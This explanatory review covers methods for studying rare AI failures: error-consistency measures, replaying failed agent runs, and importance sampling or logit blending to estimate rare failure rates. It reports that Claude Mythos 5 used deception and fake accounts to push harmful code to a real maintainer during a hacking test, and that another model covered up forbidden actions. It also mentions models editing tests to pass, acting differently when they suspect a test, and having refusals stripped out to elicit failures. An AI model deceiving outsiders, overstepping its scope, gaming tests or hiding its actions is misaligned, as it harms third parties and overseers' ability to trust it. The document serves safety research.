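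If the only outcomes are success and failure, a prompt that fails with probability p has an error of p, made up of p² squared bias and p(1−p) variance. Error incoherence then equals one minus the chance that a failed prompt fails again, so it is zero for the consistent model and 99.9% for the erratic one. Hägele and colleagues used essentially this version for programming tasks, applying it to each automatic test of a repair. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the probabilities of the answer options, in which switching between two wrong answers also counts as variance.

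The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and most ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Hard questions make models reason longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was about as accurate but clearly less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that this could still be a property of the questions, since a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The objection seems fair. Also, when Hägele and colleagues allowed the models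 to reason for longer, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore goes along with inconsistent errors but may not cause them, so cutting a model's reasoning short might not make its failures more repeatable.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

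Critics took the word "incoherence" to mean that stronger models act more chaotically. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, in a reply to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another stressed that the measure describes the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, not the number of errors. If a model's bias falls to a hundredth of its earlier level and its variance to a tenth, the model will make fewer errors, but those that remain will be less consistent than before.

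Other measures of consistency can rank the same models in the opposite order. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools such as web search, 64 times each on GPT-4o and GPT-5. They measured the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions. On the hardest level it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, so they called GPT-5 the more consistent model.

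But the chance that a failed question fails again is f + (1 − f) × ICC, where f is the failure rate and ICC is the intraclass correlation. GPT-4o failed in 93% of runs and GPT-5 in 56%, so the chance of a repeat failure was 95% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-5. GPT-5's errors were therefore less consistent by the measure of Hägele and colleagues, because GPT-4o failed so often that a second failure was almost certain. When failures are rare, f is close to zero, so their measure and the ICC agree.

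### How far the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kim and colleagues call failures systematic if they cluster on certain inputs. Hägele and colleagues call errors incoherent if they differ between runs on the same input. Failures can be both. Suppose a model fails half the time on one prompt in 500 and never on the others. All its failures come from 0.2% of its inputs, yet half of its error is variance between runs. Gemma's unsafe responses follow a similar pattern.

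Majority voting explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Kim and colleagues took majority votes, which removed most of the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

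The tasks also differ in length and difficulty. School arithmetic takes a few lines of reasoning and is easy for these models. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that errors were most consistent on short, easy questions, so the findings do not conflict for such tasks.

The question remains open for the case of most interest here, a long task on which a strong model almost never fails. Kim and colleagues studied rare failures on short tasks, and Hägele and colleagues studied common failures on tasks of many lengths. Suppose a model edits the tests in 0.1% of long programming runs. If the trend with length carries over to rare failures, rerunning a failed prompt will reproduce that failure less often than rerunning 35 × 43 reproduces Gemini's wrong answer. This is a guess until someone reruns enough of the failed prompts to check.

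"Chance" also means something different in each study, because it covers whatever the researchers didn't hold fixed. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples shown before the science and general-knowledge questions on each run, so part of what they call variance is a response to different inputs. For an AI agent, chance can include a slow website or a search engine whose results have changed.

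### Hard problem or bad run?

Coding agents provide some evidence about long tasks, although they fail often. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of two models that each attempted the same 500 software problems ten times. One model had both successes and failures on 41% of the problems, and the other on 35%. On its remaining problems, each model either succeeded all ten times or failed all ten times.

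Researchers have built programs that read a run in progress and predict whether it will fail. If such a program worked by detecting that the run was going wrong, it could point to the causes of failure. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested whether predictors work this way. They trained predictors on the text of 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. Of these runs, 994 had failed.

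Shi and Assunção scored the predictors by AUROC. This measures how often a predictor rates a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one, across all pairs of the two. Guessing gives 0.5. In 99.66% of the 494,109 pairs, the two runs were on different problems, so a predictor could score well just by recognising hard problems. The researchers therefore also looked at pairs of runs on the same problem, and split those by whether the weaker or the stronger model had failed. The table covers runs still in progress after 20 steps.

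| What the prediction is based on | All pairs | Same problem, weaker model failed | Same problem, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often other models fail the problem | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The last eight steps of the run | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| All steps so far | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The difficulty of the problem, which doesn't depend on the run, predicted failure far better than the text of the run did. On the same problem, the text-based predictors did better than chance when the weaker model had failed and worse than chance when the stronger one had. If they had detected runs going wrong, they would have beaten chance in both cases. They had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models from their text, although they weren't given the models' names. Adding their scores to a prediction based on the problem's difficulty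 and the model's identity barely changed the AUROC.

Each model attempted each problem only once in this data, so pairs of runs on the same problem compare different models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead compared runs by the same model on the same problem. Across 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, their predictors scored 0.49 to 0.50 on such pairs at every point from the second turn to the twentieth, and 0.66 to 0.67 when the researchers pooled all problems. For a set of weaker Llama models, the score on same-problem pairs rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. A weaker agent's failing runs may therefore show warning signs that a stronger agent's don't, although the two sets of runs also used different agent software.

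These predictors used fairly simple features of the text, so a better method might find something they missed. But the results show that differences in problem difficulty can strongly distort a comparison of unmatched runs.

In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the problem, 42% to differences between runs on the same problem, and only 4.6% to particular models being better at particular problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in ordinary tests comparing two models on the same questions, random variation in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did.

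A problem that models always fail may itself be faulty. In the seven-model data, 448 of the 994 failures came from 64 problems that none of the seven models solved. OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 problems on the same benchmark, so some of those 64 may have tests that reject correct repairs.

### Which inputs count?

Kim and colleagues gave each value in their templates the same weight, so one in 15 sugar problems used one cup of water. Values in real requests need not be equally common. If only the share of one-cup problems changes, the 86% figure implies the following.

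| Share of problems with one cup | Failure rate, compared with the study | Share of failures with one cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6.5 times as high | 99% |
| 1 in 15 (as in the study) | The same | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About a sixth | 8% |
| None | About a seventh | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher would be right to call one cup of water the main cause of failure if their users often write about it, and to ignore it if they hardly ever do.

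Many of a strong model's failures come from unusual inputs, and the causes of those failures may not affect ordinary use. For example, Qwen's tendency to approximate a division may also cause errors in ordinary invoices, or it may appear only with awkward numbers that nobody uses. Researchers should look for the tendency in a sample of real requests before spending weeks on its mechanism. If it appears there, the unusual input was a convenient way to find it. Otherwise, their explanation may be correct but account for none of the failures that users see.

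Ordinary use is also the wrong distribution when someone wants the model to misbehave, because that person will look for the input that works best and send it repeatedly. Against the erratic model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against the consistent model, the attacker has to find one bad prompt in 1,000, and after that, every attempt with that prompt succeeds.

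## What can be learned by replaying one failure?

The record of a failed run contains what the model read and wrote, so a researcher can give the model everything up to a chosen point and let it continue from there. Researchers call this resampling. They can also change one detail before the model continues. Resampling often takes much less compute than repeating the prompt from the start, because late in the failed run the model may already be likely to fail, and a few dozen replays are enough to estimate how likely.

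### From a record to a cause

Suppose one of the stronger model's ten failures is a run of 40 steps, where each step is one action and the reasoning before it. The researcher restores the context (all the text the model had received as input) from just after a chosen step and runs the model from there 100 times. Doing this at several steps might give the following results.

| Restart the run after | Replays in which the model edits the tests |
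|---|---|
| The prompt | 0 of 100 |
| Step 12, when the first repair fails | 2 of 100 |
| Step 25, when the second repair fails | 6 of 100 |
| Step 26, when the model writes that the test must be wrong | 71 of 100 |
| Step 30, when it opens the test file | 85 of 100 |

In every failed run of a model that rarely fails, the chance of failure rises from near zero to 100%, either suddenly or gradually. Here most of the rise comes at step 26, so the researcher should look there first.

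The replays from step 25 also show how much the remark in step 26 matters, because the model writes that step afresh each time. Suppose it makes the same remark in four of those 100 replays. If 71% of replays with the remark fail, these four account for about 2.8 of the six failures, and the other 96 fail about 3.3% of the time. Replays with the remark would then fail about 20 times as often as those without it. Everything before step 26 is identical in the two groups, so differences in the prompt or earlier events can't explain the gap.

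When a remark seems to have caused the failure, the cause could still be something else that the model tends to write in the same step. To rule that out, the researcher edits the step, for example by deleting only the remark. The model may then make the same point in other words, so the researcher also has to check for that.

Comparing two versions of a context takes few replays when failure is common in both. By the formula for statistical power given earlier, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25% takes about 55 replays of each version, while detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 whole runs of each.

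Researchers can restore the text of a context exactly, but an AI agent also acts on files, websites and other people's computers. These may have changed since the original run, and researchers must not attack them a second time. In the incidents below, investigators therefore had another AI model invent plausible responses to the agent's actions.

### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test of hacking skills. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off.

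Most of the failures came from one model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 deceived people to try to get harmful code accepted into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

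The test was faulty. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that its instructions wrongly put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that this error had pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI also said that, before the incident, it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to act as intended) needed to be told explicitly not to deceive people to gain access.

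On 23 October 2026, UK AISI published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). During the run, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation was that the model attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

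### Telling the model that its target was real

In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the failed run. When a long run fills the model's context, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that, a step known as compaction. The researchers had the failed run summarised just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They then added statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They tried nine different numbers of added statements, from none to 16, and ran 25 replays for each. An AI classifier judged whether the attack continued, counting preparations as well as completed attempts.

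The additions made no visible difference. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, so its true chance of stopping was probably below 11%. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the same summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 replays.

If the instruction had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments. In the programming example, 20,000 whole runs left the effect of a new wording uncertain. Here, 50 replays were enough to show that an explicit prohibition would have made a large difference at this point, while more information about the target would have made little or none. How often the failure would still occur is less certain, because three out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that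 such a prohibition would often come from the user or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), not from the model's own summary.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues used the same edited summaries but asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of the test instead of letting it resume its task. With about four additions to the summary, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued to attack when it resumed the task from the same summaries. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

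When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues checked the model's answers for 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although the date was correct. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

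All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person and sound arguments are easier to find for a true conclusion. Replays with a simulated target would show whether the model also makes invalid arguments that the target is real.

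In its September analysis of the four other incidents, Anthropic found similar bias by showing each tool output from the failed run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real for about 1% of its actions.

### When the model could still turn back

The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its content. In those September experiments, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how often Mythos 5 stopped.

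| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was the same in every row except the last. After three turns of the model's own activity, it had lost more than half its effect. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Similarly, XenoSpectrum reports from the analyses of the AISI incident that models that recognised the harm early attacked less often, but once an attack had begun, they almost never stopped.

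Replaying only the last few steps before a failure would mostly show the model continuing with a plan it had already chosen, possibly much earlier. In one of the September incidents, Mythos 5 settled on its harmful plan between actions 60 and 69 of a run that lasted 1,881 actions.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was luck. In another of those incidents, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of outside organisations, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run had given a misleading impression that the model corrects itself after attacking by mistake.

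Anthropic then tested what affected whether the model stopped. When it replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never stopped. Anthropic also wrote the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning, a technique called prefilling. The model stopped in every replay when Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, and in none when it wrote that the situation was simulated. Neutral opening words raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. Interrupting the model's reasoning may therefore have had some effect by itself, so researchers should compare an edit with a neutral edit, not with the untouched run.

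A 5.5% chance of stopping is more reassuring if the model gets new chances to stop as it continues. If it had an independent 5.5% chance in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same considerations kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The research model's misconduct began after its assigned target had automatically shut down, which made its task impossible. Anthropic replayed this part with an added instruction saying that if a fault made the task impossible, the model could end it with a certain command and face no penalty. When restarted near the point where it discovered the shutdown, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted around its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

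This experiment suggests a cause for the AISI incident too, since Mythos 5 also had a task it could hardly solve within the rules. The 16 additions to its summary concerned the target and the internet, so they don't test that possibility. A replay from the start could test it by correcting the instructions or giving the model permission to give up.

### Rare overall, common in one setting

A failure can be extremely rare overall and still be the usual outcome in a particular situation. For example, a situation that arises in one run in 100,000 and leads to failure 80% of the time adds only 0.0008 percentage points to the overall failure rate. By replaying a run from within that situation, researchers can estimate the 80%, but not how often the situation arises.

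The AISI incident shows how much the chance of failure can depend on the situation. Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in 21% of its runs on AISI's test. When replayed from just before it submitted the harmful code, it continued in every replay with 16 additions. Anthropic found almost no cases of comparable severity in the hundreds of millions of transcripts it searched.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one transcript. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, but none of the exercises continued the original attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party.

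| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The behaviour was not confined to one transcript. But the 60% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the exercises to test for this kind of attack.

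Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 both frequently continued the attack when they started from Mythos 5's summary, yet in the new exercises Opus 5 attempted a delivery in 1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Part of the difference arises because preparations also counted as continuing in the replays. But a model that starts from another model's summary also inherits a plan that it might never have formed itself. In its research on whether models sabotage safety work, AISI tests separately whether a model begins sabotage unprompted and whether it continues an attempt already under way.

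A low rate may not indicate restraint either. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, their written reasoning shows it was mainly because of a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For the other models, the main reason was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model held back by obstacles could start to fail once someone removes them, and its successor could fail if it is able to get around them.

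### Looking inside the model during a rare episode

Some failures are so rare that researchers have little to study beyond the records of a few episodes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, had done something forbidden during coding work and then tried to cover it up. It said this happened in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Internal features linked to concealment were active during the episodes.

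An active feature is a useful lead, but it may not be specific to misconduct. A feature linked to concealment might also be active when a model keeps a password out of a log file. To show that the feature is part of the mechanism, researchers need to measure it in ordinary coding runs that involve similar files and commands. They also need to restart the episode just before the cover-up, suppress the feature, and see whether the model conceals its actions less often.

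Anthropic's September analysis included comparisons of the first kind. In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, activations resembling words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. For the research model, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written explanations. Among 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on anyway, ten showed a stable sign of rationalisation. There was no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the 15 answers in the same set that didn't carry on, it would contain no such sign about half the time even if the sign were equally common in both groups. Anthropic calls the evidence weak, partly because the tool sometimes invents things. In these comparisons,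 Anthropic only read the models' internal states and didn't change them, so the results can't show that those states influenced what the models did.

According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, the company was "fairly confident" that the early versions were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing hidden goals. Anthropic didn't see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version. But if a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million transcripts, finding no cases is weak evidence that it's gone unless the search covers millions of transcripts.

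Researchers can get around this problem with replays, which put a new version into situations where an older one had the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic did this with recorded coding sessions, and the final Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 under both prefills Anthropic tried. The result covers destructive actions in general, which are much more common than cover-ups.

### When the model suspects a replay

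A replay often changes several things when it is supposed to change only one. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" in Mythos 5's own summary before all their experiments, so even the replay with no additions differed from the real run. This change can't explain why the attack continued, since it made the summary more accurate, but the experiments don't show how much those words had contributed to the original attack. Additions can also clash with the rest of the text. In one replay, Mythos 5 noticed that parts of its edited summary contradicted each other.

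Simulated responses create a larger problem, because a model may recognise them. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues considered Astra's awareness too high to draw conclusions from the replays and left it out of their main analysis. A model that recognises the simulation may be more willing to attack than it would be on the real internet.

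A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs, though when asked afterwards it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. The newer Claude models attacked much less and were much more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Replays alone can't settle this, because each one gives the model another chance to notice that it is being tested.

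The problem seems to be growing. In its automated audits of each recent Claude model, Anthropic has measured how often internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the results, which were 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

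### Causes outside the transcript

Replays can identify which parts of the context mattered, but not why the model reacts to them as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They also suggest that alignment training carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. They call their evidence for the role of training relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. Testing either idea would require training models in different ways and replaying the same transcript with each.

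The choice of transcript also limits what replays can show. The investigators concentrated on one run because it was the worst. Mythos 5's eight other runs with unsanctioned actions involved various other kinds of misconduct, and the prohibition that worked in this case might do little in those. A researcher who wants to explain the failures in general should replay several of them from comparable points.

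Some replays should start from successful runs, because a study of failures needs successes for comparison. Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of its 43 runs. Researchers could restart those runs from the point where the permitted methods had failed and count how often the model then acted against outsiders. If it rarely did, something specific set the nine failed runs apart. If it often did, luck had kept the model within the limits in those 34 runs, as it had for the research model that stopped when it recognised a company's name.

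## Can rare failures be made common without changing their causes?

A replay has to start from a failure, and a model that fails once in a million runs may never produce one during testing. Researchers can get more failures by altering the model, choosing riskier prompts, or starting runs partway through a failure that another model began. These methods make failures easier to collect, but the failures may have different causes from the ones the researchers wanted to explain.

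### Correcting for the change

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. Researchers draw cases from a distribution in which the event is common, then weight each case to undo the effect of the switch. With a language model, they can run an altered version that fails more often. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model responds to a certain prompt with the text y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. After n runs of the altered model, the estimate of the original's failure rate is

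(1/n) × Σ h(y<sub>i</sub>) × P(y<sub>i</sub>)/Q(y<sub>i</sub>)

where h is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. The ratio P/Q is the run's weight. If the altered model writes a text 50 times as often as the original does, that text gets a weight of 1/50. Researchers can calculate both probabilities, because each model assigns a probability to every token and the probability of a text is the product of these.

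Suppose the stronger model from the programming example edits the tests in 0.1% of its runs on one prompt. In 0.08% of runs it edits them because it misreads the instruction, and in 0.02% because it decides that the test is wrong. An altered version edits the tests in 20% of runs. If all failures with the same cause have the same weight, 1,000 runs of the altered version would give these results on average.

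| Cause | Failures | Weight of each | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the instruction | 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Decides that the test is wrong | 160 | 0.00125 | 0.2 |
| Total | 200 | | 1.0 |

Dividing the total weight by 1,000 runs gives the original's failure rate, 0.1%, or about one failure in 1,000 runs.

The weights also correct the mix of causes. In a simple count of the 200 failures, 80% come from deciding that the test is wrong and 20% from misreading the instruction. After weighting, the shares are 20% and 80%. A researcher who skipped the weights would work on the wrong problem, because an instruction clear enough to prevent every misreading would remove 20% of the altered model's failures but 80% of the original model's.

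With weights, a researcher can test a suspected cause in far fewer runs. Detecting that a change in the instruction's wording halves the original model's failure rate takes about 47,000 direct runs with each wording. If the weights behaved as in this example under both wordings, about 730 runs of the altered model with each wording would be enough.

Researchers should study the mechanism in the original model by feeding it the text of a failed run, which it could have written itself. They can then record its activations and restart the run from any point. The altered model's activations are a poor guide because the alteration may have caused whatever researchers find there.

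### When a few weights decide the result

A large sample can contain little information if its weights are very unequal. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each failure. For the 200 failures in the table it is about 62. Now suppose that 199 failures have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 0.8. The estimated failure rate is still 0.1%, but the effective sample size is only 1.6, and without that one run the estimate would have been 0.02%.

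Missing the heavily weighted run entirely would be worse. If the altered model fails in that way once in 1,000 runs on average, 37% of samples of 1,000 runs will contain no example of it. The remaining weights would all be equal, and the effective sample size would be about 200. The estimate would look reliable but be only a fifth of the true value.

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. A failure that the altered model almost never produces will usually be missing from a sample of ordinary size, just as if it were impossible. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that building an altered model that covers every kind of failure generally requires the knowledge that importance sampling was supposed to provide.

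Grading errors can also dominate the result. The altered model in the example succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, and these successes have an average weight of about 1.25 because the original model succeeds more often. One success wrongly marked as a failure would add about 0.125 percentage points to the estimate, more than doubling it. Researchers should check the failures with the largest weights by hand.

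Long runs make the weights more unequal, because each weight is a product over all the tokens the model wrote. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the original does, the weight is about 1/17,000. A programming run can contain many thousands of tokens. Tool responses don't add to the problem if they depend only on what the model did, because their probabilities cancel.

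### Building a model that fails more often

The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original model's failures. The researcher could then weight every failure equally. Nobody can build this model exactly, but it is a useful target. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal parameters, with the aim of making every failing output more likely by a similar factor.

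Angell and colleagues showed how rarely some models comply with harmful requests by sampling responses repeatedly. They also developed a way to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly remove it while the model writes, which makes refusals less likely. To keep the responses close to what the original model would write, they can mix in some of the original model's token probabilities or switch back to that model after the first few tokens. They try different settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one whose estimates should vary least.

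On Angell and colleagues' benchmarks, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. Removing more of the direction produced more harmful answers but also made the altered model less like the original, so the estimates became less stable. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct runs per request, which is too few to check the lowest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

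Researchers can change the distribution of inputs instead of the model. The five-nines study of arithmetic did this and needed up to 156 times fewer runs.

### Blending two models and extrapolating

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced in May 2026, doesn't use weights. It needs a variant of the model with less safety training or weaker safeguards. At each token, both models produce logits, the scores that determine how likely each possible next token is. The method blends them as

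α × (original's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

and picks the next token from the blend. Both models then read the text so far, including the new token, and the process repeats. When α is 0 the blend behaves like the variant, and when α is 1 it behaves like the original.

Pernice and Aranguri start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until at least half the runs fail. They then raise α again, with up to 100 runs per step, until none fail. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so they fit a line and extend it to the original model at α = 1. If a blend failed in 50% of runs at α = 0.4 and 5% at α = 0.6, each increase of 0.2 in α would divide the rate by ten, and the original should fail in 0.05% of runs.

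Extending a line magnifies small errors. Five failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of 2% or 10%. With only these two points, a rate of 2% would put the original's failure rate at about 0.003%, and 10% would put it at 0.4%. Measuring more blends reduces this uncertainty, but doesn't help if the line bends beyond the last blend measured.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, and a variant from which they had removed the refusal direction. They took 200 harmful prompts and kept those the original model never complied with in 100 runs. They then measured how well the method distinguished prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs from those that produced none. It did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling. But this test measures only how well the method ranks prompts,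 so the method could score well even if its estimated rates were all ten times too low. The importance sampling also used the variant without the tuning that Angell and colleagues consider crucial.

A commenter gave a counterexample in which a developer worries that a model will insult its users. The variant often calls them numbskulls but almost never buffoons. The original calls them numbskulls once in a million runs and buffoons once in 100,000. As researchers blend in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes common. The extrapolation therefore gives a rate of one insult per million runs, when the true rate is 11 per million. The researchers would also end up explaining why the model says "numbskull", although the original says "buffoon" ten times as often.

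No blend of the two models would solve this. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that blending logits can't recover behaviour that both models produce very rarely. Importance sampling with the variant would also miss the buffoons unless the sample was large enough to contain one.

Removing a safeguard can also cause the failures it reveals. A variant without the refusal direction complies because it can no longer refuse in the usual way. The original model still has that direction, so when it complies once in 100,000 runs, something else must have kept it from refusing, perhaps an odd turn of phrase early in its answer. Studying the variant's failures wouldn't reveal that cause.

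### Right rate, wrong failures

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked whether amplified failures resemble the original model's failures. They used versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code. They made insecure code common by reversing the change that training had made to the token probabilities and going past the starting model. They then estimated the original failure rates from a single batch of 1,024 runs, once by reweighting the failures and once by extrapolating.

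The extrapolation needs only one blend, because the slope of the line can be calculated from the failures themselves. If α here measures the strength of the amplification, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate is

E[ d log P<sub>α</sub>(y) / dα | y failed ]

which is the average, over the failures, of how fast each one's log probability changes as the amplification grows. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

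Twelve of these estimates were for longer programs, which can fail in several ways. The table shows seven of those estimates. The first column gives the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. In the last two columns, a value of 1 means the estimate matches the direct rate.

| Original failures also found by amplifying | Direct failure rate | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct rate |
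|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.2 | 0.94 |

In the first row, reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low. The 95% interval ran from about 50 to 120 times too low, which made the estimate look precise, but such an interval can't account for failures missing from the sample. The extrapolation came within about a third of the right rate even though the amplified model had produced none of the original model's 21 failing programs. An accurate rate therefore isn't evidence that the amplified failures have the same causes as the original ones.

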